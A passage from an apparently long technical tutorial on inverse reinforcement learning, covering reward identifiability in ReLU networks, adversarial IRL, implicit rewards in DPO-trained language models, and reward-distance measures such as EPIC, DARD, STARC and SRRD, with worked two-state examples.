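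An experimenter can detect confirmation bias, where a person discounts evidence against what they already believe, by making a favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person will abandon the option, while a biased person who was confident enough in it at the start will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures is enough to tell the two people apart with any desired reliability (Theorem 5.2). The test does not work for the person who misses half of the successes, because they see every failure correctly and react to a run of them as an unbiased person would.

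## What changes when the reward is a neural network?

A neural network computes a reward by passing the state and action through layers of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Many reward functions already lead to the same policy, and the network adds a second ambiguity because many parameter settings compute the same reward function.

Behavioural data can reduce the ambiguity about the reward function, particularly if they come from new environments or discount factors, but they cannot distinguish between parameter settings that compute the same function. The parameters affect the predicted behaviour only through that function, so these settings predict the same behaviour in every environment.

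### Different parameters, same reward

Most of the theory concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each hidden unit takes the sum of its inputs multiplied by its incoming weights, then adds a constant, the bias. It outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so relu(z) = max(0, z). The next layer receives this output multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight.

Let x be 1 in R and 0 in L. Two hidden units without biases can then compute the true reward of the two-state world:

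r(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

One unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. The other has −1 for both.

Swapping the two units changes the list of parameters but not the reward. A layer of h units has h! orderings, which for 64 units is about 10⁸⁹. Rescaling a unit also leaves the reward unchanged, because doubling its incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the change. Any positive factor works, so every unit has a continuous range of equivalent settings.

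A unit that never switches on can have any outgoing weight without changing the reward. In the example, −x is not positive in either state, so the unit that computes relu(−x) is inactive in both. Its outgoing weight could be −1,000 instead of −1 and the rewards in L and R would stay the same. If the world gained a state with x = −1, the reward there would be −1,000 instead of −1. If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the reward.

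Some symmetries are less obvious than reordering and rescaling units. Since relu(x) − relu(−x) = x, it is also true that relu(x − c) − relu(c − x) + c = x for any number c, so the point at which the two units switch on and off can move without changing the function. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that for networks with one hidden layer, the identity relu(x) − relu(−x) = x is the source of all symmetries other than reordering and rescaling. These additional symmetries are exceptional, because an arbitrarily small change to the parameters of any network that has them can remove them.

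### Recovering parameters from outputs

Suppose someone knows the reward function exactly and wants to recover the network's parameters. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, where some unit switches on or off. With two inputs, a unit in the first hidden layer makes a straight crease, whose position gives the unit's incoming weights and bias up to scale. A unit in the next layer makes a crease that bends wherever it crosses one from the first layer, so the bends can show which layer each crease comes from.

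*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2019) uses these boundaries to prove that an observer can often identify a network's architecture, weights and biases from its outputs alone. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) considers networks with a single output whose layers never get wider from input to output and have at least two units each before the output. It proves that for every such architecture, there is a network whose function determines its parameters up to reordering and rescaling, at least among networks without certain degeneracies, which almost all networks lack.

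The theorem guarantees only that one such network exists, and a trained network may not be like it. Phuong and Lampert build theirs so that the creases cross often enough for us to tell which layer each came from. If two creases never cross, we may not be able to tell from the function which layer either came from.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, remove the restriction on shape. If the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, the function determines the parameters up to reordering and rescaling throughout some region of parameter space. But they also construct regions where the parameters can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no smaller network of the same depth could compute it.

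Depth creates some of this extra freedom. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that a crease from the first layer can be invisible in the output because every unit in the next layer is switched off there. It also gives examples of networks whose parameters are identifiable for each pair of neighbouring layers but not for the whole network.

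Networks with different architectures can compute the same function too. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

relu(1 − relu(1 − x)) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

The left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one. Both give 0 in L and 1 in R, so either could be the true reward of the two-state world. Zhang and Bölcskei translate networks into formulas of a logic with truth values between 0 and 1. They prove that, apart from degenerate cases, two networks agree for all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the rules of the logic can turn one formula into the other.

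All these theorems assume that the outputs are known exactly over a continuous range of inputs. Someone who observes an agent's behaviour knows much less, because potential shaping leaves the outputs uncertain. In a world with finitely many states, even perfect knowledge of the reward gives the network's output at only finitely many points, which doesn't reveal the creases between them.

### Averages and standard errors

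Suppose two analysts train reward networks on the same behaviour, and their networks differ only in the order of the two units.

| | Incoming, unit 1 | Outgoing, unit 1 | Incoming, unit 2 | Outgoing, unit 2 | Reward in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Network B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the parameters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks compute the true reward, but averaging their parameters gives a network whose reward is zero everywhere. An agent with that reward would head for R with probability 0.5 instead of 0.711. Averaging the two networks' outputs gives the true reward.

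Distances between parameters are just as misleading. Networks A and B compute the same reward, but they are a distance of 4 apart, while each is only 2 away from the network that gives no reward. An analyst who judged similarity by parameter distance would wrongly conclude that A is more similar to the network that gives no reward than to B.

The same problem affects Bayesian methods. A prior usually treats all h units in a layer alike, so every reordering of the units has the same posterior probability. The posterior means of the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are therefore the same for every unit. A network built from these means acts like a single unit repeated h times, however complicated the reward is. Ramachandran and Amir's case for using the posterior mean still holds if the analyst averages the rewards instead of the parameters.

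Standard errors fail because some combinations of parameters have no effect on the function. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) defines a network's functional dimension as the number of independent ways in which small changes to its parameters can change its function. Network A has four parameters, but small changes affect its function only through the product of each unit's weights, so its functional dimension is 2. On the states L and R alone, the function depends only on the active unit's product.

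Grillo and Montúfar prove that the highest functional dimension an architecture can reach is its number of parameters minus its number of hidden units, provided each layer has a width of at least two. A reward network with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,929 parameters, and these can change in at least 128 independent directions without affecting the reward. The log-likelihood has zero curvature in these directions however much data there is, so the information matrix has no inverse and the usual formula for standard errors, which requires one, can't be used.

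An analyst can still calculate the uncertainty of an output. If the reward depends only on the state, the log-odds of heading for R in the two-state world are 0.9 times the product of the active unit's two weights. After 1,000 decisions, the standard error of this product is 0.078. Neither weight has a finite standard error, because multiplying one by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the product unchanged.

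### Comparing learned features

Analysts who want to know what a reward network responds to commonly treat its last hidden layer as a list of learned features and the final weights as their coefficients. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard reward model for language models in this way, as a large pretrained network followed by a single linear layer.

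The coefficients mean little unless the features are fixed. For example, one network might use the features "in R" and "action leads to R", with the true weights of 1 and 0. Another might learn the sum and difference of those features, with a weight of 0.5 on each. The reward is the same, but in the second network it appears to depend equally on two things.

*Identifiable Latent Bandits* (2024) can recover hidden features only up to an invertible affine map. The true features z equal Bẑ + b, where ẑ are the learned features and B is an invertible matrix. A reward of θ·z then equals (Bᵀθ)·ẑ + θ·b, so the coefficients change with the features, but each action's expected reward stays the same. An analyst can therefore compare two sets of features by testing whether such a map turns one into the other. Comparing them unit by unit could make equivalent representations look different.

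This weaker form of identification is still useful for checking whether a reward depends on something irrelevant, such as the length of an answer. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) considers several people whose rewards are linear in hidden features. It proves that a learner can recover the legitimate features up to an invertible map under certain conditions, including that everyone's reward depends on all the legitimate features and that no irrelevant feature affects everyone's reward. The second condition is strong, because the method cannot distinguish length from quality if every person in the data prefers longer answers.

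### Flexible rewards and shaping

A flexible network also makes the reward function itself harder to identify. Features such as "in R" and "changes state" removed the ambiguity earlier because they could not express a shaping term. A network that takes the state and action as inputs can assign any reward to each of the four state-action pairs, so it can compute the true reward, the heading reward and the crossing reward equally well.

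Such a network leaves one number per state undetermined, like any unrestricted reward. The reward that training produces depends on the network's starting parameters, its architecture and any penalty on large weights. These factors select a reward, as the choice rules do for linear rewards, but it is harder to work out which one they favour.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep the flexibility of a network while separating the reward from shaping. Their method trains two models against each other. A policy tries to imitate the expert, and a discriminator tries to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. In the simplest version, the discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

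D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a))/(exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

where f is a neural network and π is the current policy. The policy receives a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The expected value of −log π(a|s) is the entropy of the policy, so the policy that maximises this total is the soft-optimal policy for f at temperature 1.

Training ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess. D is then 0.5 everywhere, so f(s,a) equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. In the two-state world, f is −0.341 for heading to R and −1.241 for heading to L. This reward appears in the earlier table of explanations for the agent's behaviour, and it contains no information beyond the policy. Fu and colleagues call it a heavily entangled reward, because it scores each action by what the expert would do in the training environment.

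They therefore split f into two networks:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The network g is the reward, and h is a potential that should absorb the shaping. Restricting g to the state is essential. In the two-state world, the values of f for the two actions in L differ by 0.9, and g(L) and h(L) are the same for both, so h(R) − h(L) must be 1. Staying in R and moving from L to R have the same value of f, −0.341, which gives

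g(R) + 0.9h(R) − h(R) = g(L) + 0.9h(R) − h(L)

and therefore g(R) − g(L) = h(R) − h(L) = 1. This is the true difference in reward.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the soft-optimal value function plus a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that actions have deterministic outcomes and that a chain of links connects all the states, as in the earlier condition for state-only rewards. It also assumes that training reaches the point where the discriminator does no better than chance. The networks can be as flexible as the user likes, because the reward is identified by excluding the action from g's input.

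If g also receives the action, splitting f into g and h no longer helps identify the true reward, because the true reward with the true values as h gives the same f as the heading reward with a constant h. In an experiment with 16 states and 4 actions, Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state, but a shaped reward when g also depended on the action.

Random outcomes cause a different difficulty. The ideal f is still the logarithm of the expert's policy, which depends on the action taken in s, but g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) depends only on s and the next state s′. If the two-state agent's actions fail two times in nine, either action can lead to either state, and no choice of g and h gives the ideal f. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as an estimate of the ideal value from a single outcome, but their recovery theorem does not cover random outcomes.

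They also state a converse (Theorem 5.2), that any reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is true for rewards of the form r(s,a). If actions had no effect, an agent with a state-only reward would be indifferent between them, while one with an action-dependent reward would prefer some of them. The converse is too strong for rewards that can depend on the next state. The earlier landing reward does, and it works under any dynamics at the original discount factor.

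### Very wide networks

Neural networks also make the reward harder to fit, because the likelihood is no longer concave in the parameters and an algorithm might stop at a poor local maximum. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that very wide networks largely avoid this problem. The paper studies a reward network with one layer of m hidden units, in which the sign of each unit's outgoing weight is fixed at random and only the incoming weights are trained.

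In a very wide layer, each unit needs to change only slightly to fit the data, so the reward is almost a linear function of the parameters near their starting values. For any fixed policy, the objective is then concave in the reward parameters, up to an error proportional to 1/√m (Theorem 3). A point where the gradient is zero is therefore close to a global maximum. The algorithm alternates between one small update to its estimate of the soft-optimal values and one to the reward. The number of steps it takes to get within ε of the best solution is proportional to 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies the number of steps by 256.

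Zhang and colleagues conclude that their algorithm can recover the true reward, but Corollary 1 bounds only the difference in log-likelihood between the true and learned rewards. In the two-state world, the true, heading and crossing rewards all have the same likelihood, so this difference is zero for all three. They also argue that the best parameters are unique because the objective is nearly concave, but a concave function can have a flat top, as the log-likelihood does along the line of equivalent weights. Swapping two hidden units whose outgoing weights have the same sign also gives different parameters with the same likelihood.

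The corollary also assumes that the observer knows the true reward for an action. If this means one action in every state, the known rewards are an anchor, which identifies the reward however wide the network is. If it means one action in a single state, it removes only one of the undetermined numbers.

The corollary's formula for the amount of data is also hard to believe. It requires

2 log(2/δ)/(ε²m²(1−γ)²)

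trajectories for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 hidden units, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.07 trajectories.

In tests with a single demonstration for each of four simulated robots, the learned policies reached between 83% and 99.5% of the expert's score. This is good evidence that the algorithm imitates well, but not that it finds the true reward.

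### The reward behind a language model

Language models give a simple case of reward ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, an action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the longer text. The dynamics are therefore deterministic and known, and only the reward is missing.

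Developers often train a model to give answers with a high reward while penalising it for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. For a prompt x and a complete answer y, the model maximises the expected value of

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

where β is the strength of the penalty. This is the problem of a soft-optimal agent with temperature β that makes a single choice and has a reward of r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x). As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the solution is

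π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

An observer who has both models can calculate the first term for any answer, apart from the factor β. The second term depends only on the prompt, and the policy doesn't determine it. Adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward multiplies every exp(r(x,y)/β) for that prompt by exp(c(x)/β). It also multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

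Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the trained model with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Training has raised the odds of A from 1.5 to 9, a factor of 6, so

r(A) − r(B) = β log 6 = 1.79β

Each row of the table describes a reward and penalty that would produce exactly this model.

| Penalty strength β | Reward for A | Reward for B | Difference |
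|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 101.79 | 100 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.41 | −1.39 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

An observer who knows β can determine how much better A is than B, but not whether either is a good answer. The observer also can't tell whether A is better than an answer to a different prompt, because each prompt has its own unknown constant. These constants don't affect which of two models has the higher average reward on the same prompts, but they matter to someone who wants to know which prompts a model answers badly.

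Without β, the scale of the reward is also unknown. Human comparisons could help determine it, if the same reward explains both the comparisons and the model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Yang and colleagues describe as widely used for reward models, people prefer A to B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). This probability is 0.857 if β is 1 and 0.545 if β is 0.1. The comparisons can't determine the constant for each prompt, because they too depend only on differences between answers to the same prompt.

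An observer without the reference model cannot even tell which answer has the higher reward. If the reference probabilities had been 0.9 and 0.1, the same trained model would imply that A and B had equal rewards. If they had been 0.95 and 0.05, it would imply that B had the higher reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) uses the link between policies and rewards to train a language model on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward network. It substitutes the formula for r(x,y) into the model of those comparisons, where the Z(x) terms cancel. The trained model has an implicit reward of β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which is the third row of the table when β is 1. This reward is one representative of the feasible set. Its zero point has no special meaning, and a negative value means only that training made the answer less likely.

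Rewards for individual tokens are even more ambiguous. Suppose the prompt is "The colour of the sky" and the model answers "is blue". Adding 1 to the reward for "is" and subtracting 1 from the reward for whatever token comes next leaves the total for every complete answer unchanged. This is potential shaping without discounting, where the partial text "The colour of the sky is" has a potential of 1. Given β and the reference model, the policy determines the difference in total reward between two answers to the same prompt, but not how that difference is divided among their tokens.

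## How can two reward functions be compared directly?

Researchers can test an inverse reinforcement learning method by choosing a reward, generating behaviour from it and checking whether the method recovers it. This requires a measure of how far the inferred reward is from the true one. The measure should be unaffected by potential shaping, which cannot be inferred from the behaviour, but large when two rewards favour different behaviour.

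The simplest candidate is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two rewards. In the two-state world, the true reward and the crossing reward are 13.5 apart by this measure, although they rank all policies in the same order. The true reward and its negative, which gives −1 for every step begun in R, are only 2.8 apart.

Changes of scale cause the same problem. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a reward can be any distance from a rescaled copy of itself, while two opposite rewards can be as close as you like. For example, multiplying the true reward by 100 moves it a distance of 140, but a reward of 0.01 for being in R and a penalty of 0.01 for being there are 0.03 apart.

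Many researchers instead train a policy on the inferred reward and measure how much true reward it earns. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. It takes a lot of computation, and a low score may only mean that the training failed. A high score can also be misleading. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A and scores well. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the user's least preferred state.

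### EPIC: averaging out the shaping

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which requires no training. Its first step is canonicalisation, which replaces each reward by a standard representative of all its shaped versions:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state that the analyst draws independently from chosen distributions. The formula adds the discounted average reward for steps that begin in s′, then subtracts the average for steps that begin in s and the discounted average over all steps. If shaping lowers the reward for every step out of s by Φ(s), it also lowers the average for s by Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the change. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way.

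With uniform distributions, the true reward averages 1 over steps that begin in R, 0 over steps that begin in L, and 0.5 overall. A step from L to R therefore becomes 0 + 0.9 − 0 − 0.45 = 0.45, and staying in R becomes 1 + 0.9 − 1 − 0.45 = 0.45. Both steps that end in L become −0.45. The landing reward, which gives 0.9 for arriving in R, has the same canonical form.

The second step removes the scale by taking the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

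The analyst computes the correlation over a coverage distribution, which specifies the transitions on which the two rewards are compared and how often each occurs. The choice of distribution can decide the result. For example, the button reward gives 0.9 for pressing a button that led to R in the original world, wherever the agent lands. Depending on the distribution, its distance from the true reward could be any of the following.

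| Coverage distribution | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions of the original world | 1 | 0 |
| Every combination of state, action and next state | 0 | 0.71 |
| Transitions after an engineer swaps the buttons | −1 | 1 |

Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. To show what can go wrong without it, they built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random exploration and almost 0 on an expert's transitions, because neither often reached that state. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397.

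They also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong reward. If π_A and π_B are optimal for rewards R_A and R_B, and G_A is the expected return under R_A, then

G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16K ‖R_A‖₂ D/(1 − γ)

Here D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ is the size of the reward. K measures how much the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions the two policies make. The theorem holds for any dynamics, as long as the coverage distribution includes those transitions.

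The bound is loose. For uniform coverage of the eight combinations in the two-state world, K is 8, so the factor in front of ‖R_A‖₂ D is 1,280. The returns of the best and worst policies there differ by only 9, so the bound is uninformative unless D is below 0.01. Leaving out the four impossible combinations halves K.

### DARD: staying close to possible transitions

EPIC's averages include transitions that cannot happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has seen no examples of these, so its values for them are arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace the averages with ones that follow the environment's dynamics. Their distance is called DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), and its canonical form is

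C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels. The last term can still contain an impossible transition, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′, but the states are near one another.

Wulfe and colleagues tested the EPIC and DARD distances in a simulation where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. One of their rewards was a shaped copy of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. An agent trained on this reward did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. Under random exploration, the reward's distance from the true reward was 0 by DARD and 0.64 by EPIC.

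In a second task, with a robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. The reward learned from preferences had a smaller EPIC distance than the one learned by regression (0.165 versus 0.182), but the policy trained on it earned less (32.8 versus 82.3). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward.

DARD is a poor choice when all the transitions near a state have almost the same reward, as they do for a robot that moves in tiny time steps towards a goal. The remaining differences may be mostly noise. The method also assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same after deployment.

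### STARC: removing everything that leaves the ranking unchanged

EPIC and DARD remove shaping but not S′-redistribution, which also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), that removes both. A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward by a canonical form that is the same for all rewards differing only by shaping and S′-redistribution. The replacement must be linear.
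2. Divide the canonical reward by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to do the first step uses the value function V of any fixed policy, computed with the reward in question:

c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Averaging over the actual next state S′ removes the redistribution. Shaping a reward with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the two V terms cancel the shaping.

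If the two-state agent chooses each action with probability 0.5, its policy's values under the true reward are 4.5 in L and 5.5 in R. Under the heading reward, both values are 4.5.

| Action | True reward | Canonical form | Heading reward | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in L | 0 | 0 − 4.5 + 4.05 = −0.45 | 0 | 0 − 4.5 + 4.05 = −0.45 |
| L to R | 0 | 0 − 4.5 + 4.95 = 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 4.5 + 4.05 = 0.45 |
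| R to L | 1 | 1 − 5.5 + 4.05 = −0.45 | 0 | 0 − 4.5 + 4.05 = −0.45 |
| Stay in R | 1 | 1 − 5.5 + 4.95 = 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 4.5 + 4.05 = 0.45 |

The canonical forms are identical, so the distance is 0. The crossing reward has the same canonical form too.

Suppose the buttons are now swapped while both rewards stay attached to states and buttons. The true reward again becomes 0.45 for presses that lead to R and −0.45 for the others. The heading reward is now given for the two presses that lead to L, so its canonical form is 0.45 for those and −0.45 for the presses that lead to R. Dividing by the L2 size of 0.9 turns every entry into 0.5 or −0.5. The two rewards differ by 1 in all four entries, so their L2 distance is 2. Skalse and Abate halve the L2 distance so that the scale runs from 0 to 1, which puts the rewards at the maximum distance of 1.

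STARC distances between 0 and 1 are also informative. The false reward from the discussion of policy rankings has the same optimal policy as the true reward, so the rollout method would not detect the difference if training reached the optimum, but the STARC distance between the two rewards in the original world is 0.38.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance limits regret from both sides. Suppose a designer replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because reward R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. If J₁ is the expected return under R₁, the loss is at most

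J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂)

The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁, and U is a constant that does not depend on the rewards. With a smaller constant in place of U, the same expression is also a lower bound on the loss for at least one such pair of policies (Theorems 1 and 2). Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small. A designer using the false reward would replace the policy that alternates between the states with one that never leaves L, and lose 4.74 out of a possible 9.

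The result has a geometric explanation. As with feature counts, a policy's return is the sum of its discounted transition counts, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. A reward therefore defines a direction in the space of counts, and better policies lie further along it. Changes to a reward that do not affect the ranking of policies point out of the region that policies can occupy. After the canonical form removes these changes, the angle between two rewards determines how badly one can mislead someone who cares about the other. For the true and false rewards, this angle is 45 degrees.

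Skalse and colleagues also prove that any distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors (Proposition 7). They call their work "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards. This description is fair for worst-case regret in a known, finite environment, but EPIC was designed for a different problem.

### Which regret, and in which environment?

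Skalse and colleagues accept that EPIC bounds a kind of regret, and they extend its theorem from optimal policies to any pair of policies. But they object that the bound is proportional to the size of the reward, ‖R_A‖₂. They think the loss should be compared with the gap in return between the best and worst policies, since a loss of 1 is serious when that gap is only 1.1. EPIC gives no bound relative to this gap in any environment (Theorem 4).

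For example, suppose a reward in the two-state world includes 1,000 for choosing to stay in L and landing in R, which is impossible. The table uses uniform distributions for EPIC.

| Rewards compared | Ranking of policies | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward, with and without the extra 1,000 | Same | 0.69 | 0 |
| The true reward and its negative, both with the extra 1,000 | Opposite | 0.002 | 1 |

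In the second row, EPIC's theorem still holds, but its upper bound on the loss is more than 700, even though no policy can lose more than 9.

EPIC has an advantage when nobody knows where the reward will be used. If the impossible event became possible, the two rewards in the second row would lead to almost the same behaviour, because the 1,000 would outweigh everything else. EPIC can also detect a difference between rewards before a change in the environment makes it matter. With uniform coverage, the button reward is 0.71 from the true reward both before and after the swap. The STARC distance is 0 before the swap, which is correct for the original world but doesn't indicate what will happen when the buttons change.

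Skalse and colleagues do not consider the dependence on dynamics a serious limitation. An analyst who wants to use the reward in another environment can compute the distance with the new dynamics. This requires only samples of transitions, but the new environment must be available to sample. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret for all environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same and the regret is zero for any two rewards.

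DARD falls between the two. It requires the dynamics, but nobody has proved a regret bound for it. Skalse and colleagues also give an example where it assigns a nonzero distance to two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions. Their example includes those transitions in the coverage distribution, whereas Wulfe and colleagues sample transitions from the environment, so the problem may be milder in practice.

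### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards, using 49,152 pairs of rewards. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they calculated the regret from optimising one reward when the other was correct.

| Canonical form (L2 for size and distance) | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
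| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, with values under the random policy | 0.856 |

Using sums of absolute differences instead of L2 raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm mattered much more for EPIC's canonical form, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with one combination of norms. STARC's canonical form beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations, so its advantage does not depend on one particular choice. The test computed regret only from optimal policies, so it did not check the theorems' claim about all pairs of policies.

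The distances in that experiment were exact. In larger environments, analysts have to estimate them from samples, and STARC did less well there. Skalse and colleagues estimated how far reward functions were from the true reward in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions. They did not halve the L2 distance, so the scale runs from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
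|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the first distance should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues think the first estimate is so high because the calculation adds absolute values, which prevents sampling errors from cancelling. They consider this acceptable for ranking rewards, but an analyst who obtained 0.90 for a single learned reward could not tell whether that reward was equivalent to the true one or substantially wrong. Estimating the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it would at least show what estimate to expect for an equivalent reward in that environment.

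### Rewards known on only a few transitions

Sometimes the analyst has only a record of transitions and their rewards. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of a starting cell and a next cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that EPIC's sample estimate fails to cancel shaping in such cases. The estimate divides the sum of the observed rewards by the number of transitions that full coverage would include, so its averages are wrong.

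One demonstration used eight states and 1,000 random shapings of the same reward. The canonical reward for a given transition should be the same under every shaping. Its standard deviation across the shapings was 0 when the sample included every transition, 2.84 when about a third were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing. For comparison, the unshaped reward was 1.

Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), averages over the transitions that the sample does contain. This alone would leave some shaping behind, so the canonical form has four extra terms to cancel it:

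C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)]

States in S₁ follow s′, and states in S₂ follow s. S₃ covers all the starting states in the sample, and S₄ covers the states that follow them. States in S₅ follow those in S₁, and states in S₆ follow those in S₂. The first six reward terms, including R(s,a,s′), use steps that the agent could take, so the sample is likely to contain them. Only the last two terms pair states that the agent may not be able to move between in one step.

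The leftover shaping, as a fraction of the largest possible canonical reward, is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward (Theorem 1). The theorem assumes that almost no possible steps are missing. These are only upper bounds, so SRRD may not always have the smallest error.

In experiments on 20 × 20 grids, the SRRD distance between samples of two equivalent rewards fell towards 0 at lower coverage than the EPIC or DARD distance did. Nyanhongo and colleagues then used the distances to guess which agent had produced a reward, by finding the most similar rewards from known agents. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and than DARD in 24. Its lead was largest for hand-written rewards with added shaping, which SRRD was designed to handle, and was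 often only a point or two for rewards inferred from behaviour.

They did not include STARC among the alternatives, because computing a value function can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which direct comparison is supposed to avoid. The computation is substantial, but the value function is for a fixed policy, so the analyst does not have to search for a good policy.

### Comparing returns and rankings

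A simpler approach is to add up each reward over whole episodes and correlate the totals. Gleave and colleagues turn this correlation into a distance, which they call episode return correlation. If all episodes start in the same state and are long enough, shaping changes every total by the same amount and doesn't affect the correlation. With random starting states, shaping changes the totals by different amounts, so it can affect the correlation.

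The crossing reward is the true reward shaped with a potential of 10 on R, so it lowers the total of every episode that starts there by 10.

| Episode | Total true reward | Total crossing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start in L and stay | 0 | 0 |
| Start in L, go to R and stay | 9 | 9 |
| Start in R, go to L and stay | 1 | −9 |
| Start in R and stay | 10 | 0 |

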